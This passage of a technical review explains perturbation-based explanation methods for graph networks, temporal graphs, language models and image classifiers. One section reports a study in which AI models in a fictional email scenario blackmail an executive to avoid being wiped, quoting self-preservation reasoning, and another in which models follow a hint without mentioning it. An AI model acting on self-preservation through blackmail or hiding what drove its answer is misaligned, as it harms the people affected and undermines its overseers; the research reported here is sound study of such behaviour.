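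The researchers excluded the networks trained on one dataset because they classified little better than chance. That left 11 combinations, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. D was positive in 10 of them, and in nine each ranking did better than the other on the test that matched how it was built. For GIN, the results of the two operations agreed to within 0.00001, as expected from the proof.

In one of the two exceptions, an artificial task about the distance between two shapes, the silencing ranking did better in both tests, but by a much larger margin in its own test. In the other, the GNN had to recognise which of two small shapes a graph contains. D was positive for networks with two layers and negative for deeper ones, and its average was consistent with zero.

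The results also depended on how edges were removed and how the output was measured. GNN software usually stores an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and the main experiment ranked and removed arcs separately. Removing one arc stops messages from node A to node B but not from B to A. When the researchers treated both arcs as one edge, D was positive in all 11 combinations and each ranking scored best on its own test. When they kept the arcs separate but measured the output as the gap between the predicted class and the others, D was positive in only nine.

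A benchmark can therefore favour an explanation method just because the method and the benchmark remove edges in the same way. But the effect was much less consistent for GNNExplainer, the best-known explanation method for GNNs. Its two versions each won their own test in only four of the 11 combinations. When the researchers tested one GNNExplainer ranking with both operations, the scores clearly differed in seven combinations, sometimes in favour of deletion and sometimes of silencing.

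Di Mauro and colleagues call the GNNExplainer results exploratory. The method starts from random numbers, and different starts on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings. The main test used 100 rounds of adjustment, but in a separate pilot the rankings hadn't reliably settled even after 1,600.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors point out. All three GATv2 combinations involve molecules, so the results may not hold for attention networks on other kinds of graph. The researchers also expanded the experiment and chose the main output measure after discarding an earlier run, but before seeing the final comparison. They don't claim that either operation is correct in general. Deletion can create impossible molecules, and silencing can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training.

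### Learning which edges to keep

Because there are too many sets of edges to test, GNNExplainer starts by keeping a fraction of every edge. To explain the classification of a node, it works as follows:

1. Take the part of the graph whose messages can reach the node.
2. Give each edge a number between 0 and 1 and multiply the edge by it, so that 1 keeps the edge and 0 removes it.
3. Run the GNN on this graph and adjust the numbers by gradient descent, so that the GNN still predicts the same class with as few edges as possible.
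4. Do the same for the node attributes, replacing the hidden ones with values drawn from the data.
5. Discard the edges with low numbers and return the rest as a subgraph, together with the most important attributes.

For the edges, step 3 minimises, in simplified form,

−log P(c | masked graph) + λ · (sum of the edge numbers),

where c is the predicted class and λ is the penalty per edge. A further penalty pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1. Suppose the GNN is 95% confident with all 20 edges and 90% confident with only five of them. With λ = 0.01, keeping everything costs 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and keeping five edges costs 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16, so the method prefers the five.

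Ying and colleagues derive their method from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the subgraph reduces the uncertainty about the prediction. The method measures this uncertainty once, on a single graph with fractional edges, although ideally it would average the uncertainty over many subgraphs made of whole edges. The mathematical argument for this shortcut assumes convexity. Ying and colleagues admit that this assumption doesn't hold for neural networks, but they found that the shortcut often led to good explanations.

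In one test, the researchers attached five-node "houses" to a larger random graph and trained a GNN to recognise each node's place in a house. GNNExplainer picked out the house. Across four artificial datasets, it identified the right edges 17.1% more accurately on average than methods based on gradients or attention. However, the researchers capped each explanation at the size of the correct answer, which a user wouldn't normally know.

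Like Dynamask, GNNExplainer can keep one of two interchangeable parts, such as two nitro groups, and discard the other. This may be one reason different random starts give different explanations.

### Training one explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer has to repeat the optimisation for every prediction. PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one neural network that can explain many predictions. This network looks at the states that the GNN has computed for the two nodes of an edge and gives the edge a score ω. As *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes, PGExplainer then calculates how much of the edge to keep:

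e = σ((ω + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, e is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the formula acts like a weighted coin toss. With ω = 2, for example, the edge is kept about 88% of the time. But e still changes smoothly with ω, so the program can use gradients to train the network. Training favours subgraphs that preserve the GNN's prediction and penalises keeping many edges.

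Once the explainer is trained, it can explain another graph without new optimisation. *Parameterized Explainer* reports a significant speed-up and, for graph classification, up to 24.7% better accuracy at finding the right edges than the best earlier method.

*Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes that PGExplainer makes two simplifications. It perturbs only the edges, not the node attributes, and it chooses each edge independently. Suppose information can travel along either of two routes with two edges each, and PGExplainer keeps each edge half the time. Both routes will then be broken in 9/16 of the random subgraphs. PGExplainer can avoid this by raising the scores of one route, but it can't represent the rule "keep one whole route or the other".

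Both methods rely on gradients, and PGExplainer also uses the GNN's internal node states, so neither works in this form for someone who can only run the GNN.

### Searching for a connected subgraph

SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), scores whole subgraphs by their Shapley values and returns a high-scoring one. It starts with the complete graph and builds a search tree in which each branch removes more nodes. It explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which visits branches more often if they have led to high-scoring subgraphs so far.

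To save time, it calculates this value using only nodes close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph. This is an approximation when the GNN classifies whole graphs, because distant nodes can still interact when the GNN combines the final states of all nodes.

SubgraphX can credit a nitro group as a unit, even if removing one of its bonds has no effect. But it always keeps every edge between the nodes it selects, so if three people are all friends with one another, it can't show that only two of the friendships mattered. It is also slow. According to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the search trees grow exponentially, which rules out large graphs. Di Mauro and colleagues completed a comparison with SubgraphX on only nine of their 11 combinations.

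| Method | What it perturbs | What it optimises | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | edges and node attributes, by fractions | same prediction with few edges, separately for each prediction | edges above a threshold and selected attributes |
| PGExplainer | edges, by random draws | same prediction with few edges, over many graphs | a score for each edge |
| SubgraphX | groups of nodes | Shapley value of a subgraph | one connected subgraph |

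### Keeping the subgraph realistic

All three methods run the GNN on graphs of a kind that may be absent from its training data. Suppose the explanation of a molecule's classification is a nitro group. To test whether the nitro group is enough to produce that classification, we would want to know what the GNN predicts for molecules that contain one. GNNExplainer instead runs the GNN on something close to a nitro group alone. The first test corresponds to conditional replacement, and the second to using a baseline.

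*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the conditional definition of a sufficient explanation but notes that the required distribution is usually difficult to calculate. Its method, STORE, first uses an existing explainer to find the important edges. It then creates graphs with randomly varied edge weights based on that explanation, and retrains a stand-in for the original GNN on them. Like the retrained text classifiers of Hase and colleagues, the stand-in learns to handle partial inputs, but explanations of it may not describe the original network.

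*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains two networks against each other. A generator proposes an explanation, and a discriminator tries to tell it apart from a "real" one. The generator is trained both to fool the discriminator and to produce explanations that preserve the original GNN's prediction.

But nobody has real explanations of an ordinary GNN to train on. Li and colleagues create training examples by occluding one edge at a time, so the generator learns from examples that may already contain the errors of occlusion. A discriminator trained on these examples can reject explanations that don't resemble them, but it can't detect errors in the examples themselves.

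The problem also affects counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the graph that would change the prediction. Suppose a GNN distinguishes trees, which have no cycles, from graphs with a cycle. Deleting edges from a tree cannot create a cycle, so if a method deletes a few and the GNN then predicts "cycle", the method has found a weakness of the GNN rather than a reason for its original prediction.

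*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) examines such a task. Its method, XPlore, isn't limited to deletions. When the researchers compared numerical summaries of the graphs, the trees altered by XPlore fell among the real graphs with cycles, while those altered by competing methods stayed among the trees, even though the GNN's answer had changed. XPlore's graphs were also more similar to the originals than those of competing methods that made changes of similar size. But the paper acknowledges that XPlore still exploits the GNN's reactions to unfamiliar graphs to some extent.

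### Keeping the subgraph connected

A chemist can make more sense of a complete nitro group than of five bonds scattered over a molecule. When GNNExplainer explains the classification of a single node, it tends to return a connected subgraph, because a disconnected piece couldn't send messages to that node. This doesn't hold for the classification of whole graphs, where the final step combines all the nodes, connected or not.

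Ying and colleagues suggest that chemists can keep only the largest connected piece. This works if the GNN relied on one group of atoms, but if it relied on two groups at opposite ends of a molecule, the chemist will see only one.

*On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) proposes Greedy Edge-wise Composition, which builds the subgraph one edge at a time, aiming for one that is both well connected and high-scoring. The paper's graphs represent computer programs, where each node is a block of instructions and each edge shows which block can run after another. Most earlier studies selected only the edges with the highest scores, which can leave an analyst with fragments of a program.

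Connectedness makes an explanation easier to read, but it doesn't make it more faithful. If a GNN detects malware from two suspicious blocks that are far apart, a connected subgraph that contains both has to include the harmless blocks between them. An analyst could then waste time investigating those harmless blocks.

### Graphs that change over time

In some graphs, the edges stay the same while the attributes change. For example, a city's roads connect the same traffic sensors all day, but the speeds at those sensors vary. A temporal GNN processes such data one time step at a time, combining the new attributes with messages kept from the previous step and passing messages along the same edges each time.

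Vu and Thai, in *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2023), prove that some facts about a temporal graph neural network can't be found by perturbing its input. For each proof, they construct two models that work differently inside but respond identically to every perturbation a method is allowed to make. The method must then give both models the same explanation, so it can't reveal how they differ.

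Some methods change only the nodes' attributes. In one example, four nodes form a square, and a model has to report at one corner the highest value seen at the opposite corner. One model sends this value along the left side and another sends it along the right. Changing the attributes affects both models' outputs in the same way, so it doesn't reveal which route a model uses. The proof requires the attributes to stay below some limit K, because each model blocks the unused route by subtracting a large constant from its messages, and a large enough value would still get through. However, K can be arbitrarily high.

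Deleting an edge on the left would distinguish these two models, but methods that only delete edges can miss other differences. Suppose three nodes are in a line, with values of 5 at the middle node and 3 at the far end. At the near end, one model returns the higher of these two values, and another returns only the middle node's value. Both return 5. Deleting the edge next to the near node makes both return 0, and deleting the other edge leaves both at 5. Edge deletion therefore can't show whether a model uses the far node's value. Changing that value to 8 would, because only the first model would then return 8.

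These two results also apply to ordinary GNNs, which have no time steps. The last result applies only to temporal GNNs, and it holds even for methods that can both change attributes and delete edges.

Three nodes are again in a line, and the model has to report at the near end the highest value seen so far at the far end. Suppose the far node has a value of 8 at the first step and 5 at the second. One model sends each value along the line, and the near node stores the highest one it has received. In the other model, the far node stores its own highest value and sends that. Both return 8, and they agree for any other values below K.

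Deleting an edge doesn't distinguish the two models, because each uses one list of edges for the whole series. A deleted edge is missing at every time step, so nothing ever reaches the near node and both models return 0. If we could delete the edge only at the second step, the models would give different answers. The model that stores the 8 in the near node would still return 8, but the one that stores it in the far node would return 0 because the near node would receive nothing.

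Vu and Thai suggest this kind of "temporal perturbation" as a direction for new methods. It would increase the number of features, since 50 roads over 12 time steps make 600 combinations. It would also require giving the model a different list of edges at each step, which may not be possible for someone who can only run the finished model.

A driver who only wants to know which speeds led to a traffic forecast doesn't need to tell such models apart. But a traffic engineer might want to know what happens if the connection to a sensor fails for a few minutes, and the models behave differently in that case.

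Vu and Thai's experiments show that the problem isn't limited to networks with hand-picked weights. They combined separately trained layers into pairs of temporal GNNs that predicted traffic speeds in Shenzhen and Los Angeles. The two models in each pair always gave the same outputs but used different nodes to carry information over time. Vu and Thai say such failures can occur frequently. But they built these pairs deliberately, so the experiments show only that the failures are possible.

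They also tested GNNExplainer on an ordinary GNN that sends a signal around a ring of six nodes. When it perturbed only nodes, it found all the edges that carried the signal but also marked half of the irrelevant ones. When it perturbed both nodes and edges, it found only half of the right edges and marked a quarter of the irrelevant ones. Removing one edge at a time gave a perfect result. The task suits single-edge removal because the signal has only one route to each destination and every edge on it is necessary.

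In other temporal graphs, the edges are events, such as purchases or messages between friends. Xia, Lai and colleagues, in *Explaining Temporal Graph Models through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, treat such a graph as a sequence of events, so their method, T-GNNExplainer, can assess each event separately. This matters because several events between the same two nodes can differ in importance depending on when they happened, as *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024) points out. For example, a customer may have bought from the same shop in March and in June, and only the June purchase may have affected a recommendation.

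One purchase can be removed without removing the other, which isn't possible with the roads in Vu and Thai's models. But explaining a prediction from events still requires choosing a subgraph, now with time as an extra dimension. *GRExplainer* (2025) criticises methods that keep every event above some threshold, because the result is often disconnected. It trains a model that builds a connected subgraph by adding nodes one at a time and predicting how each connects to the earlier ones. It also saves time by working with sequences of nodes instead of edges, since most real graphs have far fewer nodes than edges.

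*Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks* builds the explanation into the model instead of explaining a finished one, on the grounds that developers have to keep retraining a model when its graph keeps changing. This helps a company that is about to train a new model, but it can't explain a prediction that an existing model has already made.

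## How can part of a text or an image be removed?

Deleting a word is technically simpler than deleting a table column, because a language model accepts texts of different lengths. But the shorter text may mean something quite different.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film was not good" a 90% probability of being negative, and we want to know how much "not" contributed. We can delete the word, replace it with a mask token, or let a language model fill the gap. The language model might suggest "very" 60% of the time and "not" 40% of the time.

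| Replacement | New text | Probability of "negative" | Attribution of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film was good | 10% | 80 points |
| Mask token | The film was (mask) good | 50% | 40 points |
| Likely word | The film was very good, or the original text | 5% or 90%, on average 39% | 51 points |

Deletion gives the classifier a review in which the critic liked the film, rather than one that leaves her opinion unknown. It also moves "good" from fifth place to fourth, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) points out that a language model's representation of a word often depends on its position.

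Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in place, but Hase and colleagues showed that the output can then depend on the random seed. We can instead use a word that is likely in context, which gives a normal sentence, but 40% of the time that word is the one we removed. Similarly, a good generator can put back the peak of a heartbeat.

The word "good" is harder to score. Suppose the classifier gives "The film was not" a 60% probability of being negative and "The film was" 50%. With deletion, adding "good" to "The film was" lowers the probability by 40 points, while adding it to "The film was not" raises it by 30. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −5 points, while "not" gets 45. A reader might conclude that "good" hardly matters, although the sentence makes no judgement without it. Scoring "not good" as one phrase, which gets 40 points, avoids this.

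Another option is to look for edits instead of scores. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes MiCE, which searches for edits that flip a classifier's prediction, and Polyjuice, which generates varied, realistic rewrites. Someone who sees that changing "not" to "very" flips the prediction doesn't have to interpret a number, but learns about only one alternative.

### Words, sentences or passages?

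If a language model splits "unhelpful" into the tokens "un" and "helpful", removing the first token reverses the meaning, and a user gets separate scores for two fragments of one word.

Larger features are easier to read and need fewer model calls. Many chatbots retrieve passages from a document collection before answering a question. If a prompt contains 10 passages of 8 sentences with 15 words each, there are 1,200 words, 80 sentences or 10 passages to remove. Passages suit a user who wants to know which source to check. Sentences are more precise but often depend on each other. If we remove the first sentence from "The museum opens at nine. It closes at five.", a reader can no longer tell what closes at five.

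Even when the features are whole sentences, they can outnumber the model calls. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) applies LIME's procedure to the sentences of a prompt. It fits the linear model to the probability of the original answer, with a penalty that sets most of the slopes to zero. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 perturbed copies of each conversation. Many different sets of 77 slopes fit 64 outputs equally well, so which sentences get a nonzero score depends largely on the penalty.

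In long conversations, the direct source of an answer may be an earlier answer by the same model. *Tokengeist* therefore traces the answer to earlier sentences, then traces those sentences to their own sources, and so on. With ContextCite as the scoring method and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of correct sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. The method is much less accurate at finding the exact stretches of text within a source, although a combined measure of precision and recall for this task rose from 8.7 to 40.3 out of 100.

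### What should we measure when the output is a text?

F(S) can be the number a classifier returns, but a language model returns text, so someone has to decide how to convert that text into a number.

One choice is the probability of the original answer. The model generates an answer one token at a time, so the logarithm of the probability of an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … is

log P(answer) = Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

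*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) removes part of the prompt, feeds the model the original answer token by token, and records the probability the model assigns to each token. When its models sample their words at random, it first runs each prompt 500 times and explains the most frequent answer. Once that answer is chosen, it doesn't need to generate new ones, so chance no longer affects the scores.

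The probability of an answer depends on its wording as well as its content. If removing a sentence makes the model answer "Curie" instead of "Marie Curie", the original answer becomes less likely even though the new one is equally correct. Feeding in the original tokens can also hide the effect of a removal, because "Curie" is a likely next word after "Marie" even without the passage that named her.

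Methods that measure probabilities also differ in what they put in place of the removed text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares several. Two replace a sentence with markers that normally signal the end of a text. One of these measures the drop in the answer's log-probability, and the other measures the shift in the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. A third, ReAGent, fills the gap with words that another language model predicts. The end markers may not be neutral, because a model could treat the text before them as unrelated to the question.

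A second choice is to generate a new answer and measure its similarity to the original. *llmSHAP* does this in its experiments by converting both answers into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and comparing their directions. This method tolerates rewording, but sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe", can also have similar embeddings.

The third choice is a task score, such as whether the answer is correct or has changed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divides prompts into three components, removes each in turn, and counts how often the answer changes. In one arithmetic problem, two people work together on a 360-piece puzzle, one placing 4 pieces per minute and the other 2, and the model has to say how many hours they need. With the full prompt, all five sampled answers were 1. Without the instruction to convert to hours,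 the model usually answered 60, the correct number of minutes. The score counts this as a complete change, even though the model did the same arithmetic.

### When the answer varies by chance

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Five samples give only a rough estimate of how often an answer changes. If the true rate is 50%, the typical error is 22 percentage points with five samples and 5 points with 100.

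Random answers can also break the Shapley value's best-known property, that the attributions add up to the total. With two passages, a and b, the output for a alone is used twice. It is added to a's attribution and subtracted from b's, each time with a weight of one half. If the program generates a new answer each time, it might get a similarity of 0.8 for the first use and 0.6 for the second, and the attributions would then add up to 0.1 too much. *llmSHAP* proves that storing the first answer and reusing it restores the correct sum. But the stored 0.8 may be too high by chance, so the individual attributions can be wrong even when their sum is right. Averaging several answers for each set of passages reduces this error but requires more calls.

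Even when the answer does change, the removed content may not be the reason. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that any change to a prompt, even a harmless rewording, may change a model's answer. It proposes comparing the effect of a targeted edit, such as swapping a person's gender, with the effect of edits that shouldn't matter. If removing a sentence changes 12% of answers and rewording it changes 10%, the removal is only weak evidence that the sentence's content matters.

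*MaxShapley* (2025) calculates how much each retrieved source contributed to a search engine's answer. Ordinary Shapley values would require a new answer for every set of sources and a language model to judge each one, and such judgements are sensitive to wording, order and length. *MaxShapley* instead divides the displayed answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and calculates the Shapley values from those scores. This is more stable, but it measures how well a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it.

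### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage can leave an answer unchanged even when the passage supports it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of documentation stating that a command works in an old version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, it gives the same answer without the documentation, so a removal-based method gives the documentation a score near zero. The user can't tell from that score whether the documentation is irrelevant or redundant.

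This resembles the bank that accepts either a job or a guarantor, except that nobody can remove the model's own knowledge. That knowledge is present in every set, so even the passage's Shapley value is zero.

Trinh and colleagues compared a model before and after training it further on the relevant knowledge. They tested ContextCite and three other methods: AttriBoT approximates occlusion, TracLLM combines a search with removal scores, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with the retrieval of similar examples. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

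| Method | Gain recovered by the top segment alone | Gain lost without the top segment | Agreement of rankings before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The "gain" is how much the full context improves the original model's accuracy. TokenShapley's top segment alone recovered almost half of this gain, but removing it reduced the gain very little, presumably because other segments contained the same information. The last column shows how similar the rankings are, with most weight given to the top ranks. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

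Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge, reasoning that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. This standard suits someone who is checking the evidence for an answer and wants to see every supporting passage. But if the user wants to know what would happen without the passage, its score should be zero when the model already has the knowledge. A ranking that changes after training may therefore correctly show that the model no longer needs the passage.

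The researchers also built a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three segments from the training material and three from material the model had never seen. None of the methods could reliably separate the two kinds. But the test used only questions that the trained model could answer without any context, so the model didn't strictly need either kind, which makes the task especially hard for methods that remove segments.

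### Resampling a step of written reasoning

Many recent language models generate written reasoning before they answer. The sentences of this reasoning are also features, because they become part of the model's input as it continues. But each sentence is based partly on the earlier ones, so if we delete one from the middle and leave the rest, the later sentences may still contain the deleted sentence's conclusions.

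Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore replace a sentence and let the model write everything after it again:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence being tested.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times, each time writing a new sentence, the rest of the reasoning and a final answer.
3. Use only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
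4. Let the model continue another 100 times with the original sentence in place.
5. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D[p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | the original sentence)].

If the model answers 19 in 90% of cases with the original sentence, but splits its answers evenly between 19 and 20 with a different one, the original sentence's importance is 0.51. Like FIT's scores for time series, this number doesn't show which answer the sentence favoured.

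The researchers applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 family. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt, for example by going back to an earlier step, mattered more on average than sentences that performed calculations.

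In an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect instead. The two results are compatible because a calculation supplies a number the model needs for its answer, but once the model has settled on a plan, it would probably do the calculation anyway.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20 bits, from five digits with four bits each. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. If the model then decides to check the first digit, that decision can matter more than the arithmetic that follows.

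Bogdan and colleagues compared their resampling method with one that stops the model from attending to a sentence and measures the effect on later sentences. The rank correlation between the two was positive for 19 of the 20 solutions but averaged only 0.20. They note that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. With ten problems and such a weak correlation, the general pattern is more trustworthy than the score of any one sentence.

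### What if the model repeats the removed sentence?

After we replace a sentence, the model may express the same idea two sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by resampling each time the idea returns. It defines a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep its idea out of the text. It then calculates the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

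The researchers studied a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe the system. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail. They took 20 such responses from each model and resampled every sentence of the reasoning 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence", disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001–0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

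Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, because a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes. The filter also has a drawback. If an idea nearly always returns, the few continuations without it may be unusual in other ways that could also change the outcome.

Earlier researchers had usually edited a model's reasoning by hand. To compare this with other approaches, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for instance by expressing doubt. They wrote some of these sentences themselves, took some from other models or from the same model in another context, and got others by resampling at the insertion point until the model produced a sentence with the right meaning. The table shows how the text near the insertion changed.

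| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than the other insertions, although the difference in changes of plan was small for blackmail. The final outcomes differed more, with the other insertions having effects close to zero and some resampled sentences eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing altogether.

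Resampling is a form of conditional replacement, because the model draws the new sentence from what it might plausibly have written at that point. It is therefore better than inserting a handwritten sentence for testing how the model's own reasoning leads to its answers. A handwritten sentence is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether inserting a warning would stop the blackmail.

Written reasoning also complicates attributions for the prompt. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. As they copied more sentences, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. Removing the hint but keeping the original reasoning could therefore make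 the hint seem unimportant, because its influence is already in the text.

Testing every sentence this thoroughly is slow, and the researchers consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. In a study of job applications, they instead generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that most strongly favoured rejection. This approach shows the average effect of a kind of sentence, not its effect in a particular decision.

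### Pixels, squares and segments of an image

Removing a single pixel, like removing a single reading from a time series, usually changes little. Removing a square patch takes away more information, but one square can contain part of a dog's ear and part of the sofa behind it. Many programs therefore use superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. These follow the edges of objects more closely, though a dog with black and white fur may still be split into several superpixels. If we paint a superpixel grey, its outline can reveal the shape of what it covered.

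RISE avoids fixed boundaries. It runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). This produces a score for every pixel, but the method still has to fill the hidden areas with something.

The choice of feature can limit the choice of replacement. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills gaps with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. It uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels because the model has difficulty filling single pixels scattered over an image.

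### How blank patches mislead a classifier

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that a classifier can react strongly to whatever replaces the removed parts of an image. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, the convolutional network ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing. Across many photographs with half their patches blacked out, the network's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". The researchers call this missingness bias.

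Other colours gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise what was in a completely blurred photograph. Superpixels didn't solve the problem either.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and needs a complete rectangle of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token that includes the patch's position. We can drop some of these tokens and run the network on the rest. A vision transformer tested this way usually still predicted the original class or a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. Blacking out patches affected the transformer much less than it affected ResNet-50, but dropping them worked better.

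The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the explanations for different colours agreed little more than random ones would. For the vision transformer they agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were dropped rather than filled with a colour. Dropping patches removes an arbitrary choice but does not prove that the explanation is right. Training ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing also reduced the bias, but it produced a different network.

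### What researchers have found since

Blacking out patches can still strongly bias a vision transformer's predictions. Sridhar and colleagues trained one to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified a full scan as showing a tumour, but classified the same scan as healthy when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. More generally, black patches shifted its predictions towards "healthy".

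One way to measure the bias is to compare how often the model predicts each class with and without missing patches. If the model classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 90% of the perturbed ones, the divergence between the two distributions is 0.37. But a model that assigned perturbed scans to the two classes at random, half to each, would have no bias by this measure.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw scores z:

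z′ = Wz + b.

MCal fits the table of numbers W and the list b so that the adjusted prediction for a perturbed input matches the model's prediction for the complete one. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. Unlike ReCalX, which divides all scores by the same number, MCal can change a prediction from "healthy" back to "tumour". It often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the vision transformer to ignore the missing patches did. The tests also included medical questions in text, with words replaced by the placeholder "UNKWORDS". On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP picked out with MCal better preserved the prediction by themselves.

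MCal can't recover information that the model lost when it processed the perturbed image. It also needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial language models don't provide. MCal learns to reproduce the original prediction even when the black patches cover the tumour. As with retrained models, the adjusted output then partly reflects how common tumours are among scans that the model treats as similar.

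Generated replacements have become more practical. Abhishek and Kamath report that an early method, which sampled each patch from its distribution given the surrounding pixels, took 70 minutes per explanation. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion to test a program that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. They replaced the seals in 44 photographs with ice or water, and the program no longer found any seals in 36 of them. They also placed the original seals against 15 new backgrounds, and the program missed them in only 6.4% of the pictures.

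The researchers conclude that the program relies on the seals' shape rather than their surroundings. The results with new backgrounds support the claim that it doesn't rely on the surroundings. But replacing a whole seal removes its shape, colour and texture together, so it can't show which of them the program used.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also asked the generator to replace the seals with boats. It produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the program still detected a seal in half of those. Boats that looked alike could give opposite results, as when the program ignored one and labelled another a seal with 45% confidence. One generated boat is therefore not enough to show how the program reacts to boats.

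## Can removing features show whether an explanation is right?

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a model's output, so researchers usually check an explanation by its deletion fidelity, the change in output when they remove the features it ranks highest. This deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature, or the top few percent, and run the model again.
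3. Continue down the ranking and record the output each time.
4. Do the same with a random ranking and compare the results.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog. Blacking out the 10% of patches that an explanation ranks highest lowers its confidence to 40%. If blacking out a random 10% lowers it to 70%, then 20 of the 50 points lost are the effect of blacking out patches anywhere in the image, and only the other 30 can be attributed to the explanation's ranking.

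A retention test instead keeps only the top-ranked features and replaces the rest, and the output should stay close to the original.

A large drop is therefore weak evidence that an explanation found the right features. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, describe how Šimić and colleagues dealt with this for time series in 2022. Some replacements change a prediction wherever in the series they go, so Šimić and colleagues compared two orders of removal, one starting with the most important features and one starting with the least important. The simplest score of this kind, the degradation score, is

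(1/m) · Σ [L(i) − M(i)],

where the sum runs over m steps. M(i) is the probability of the predicted class after i steps of removing the most important features first, and L(i) is the same probability with the least important first. If M is 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 over three steps and L is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.43. A score of 0 means that the ranking did no better than its own reverse.

### The test needs a replacement too

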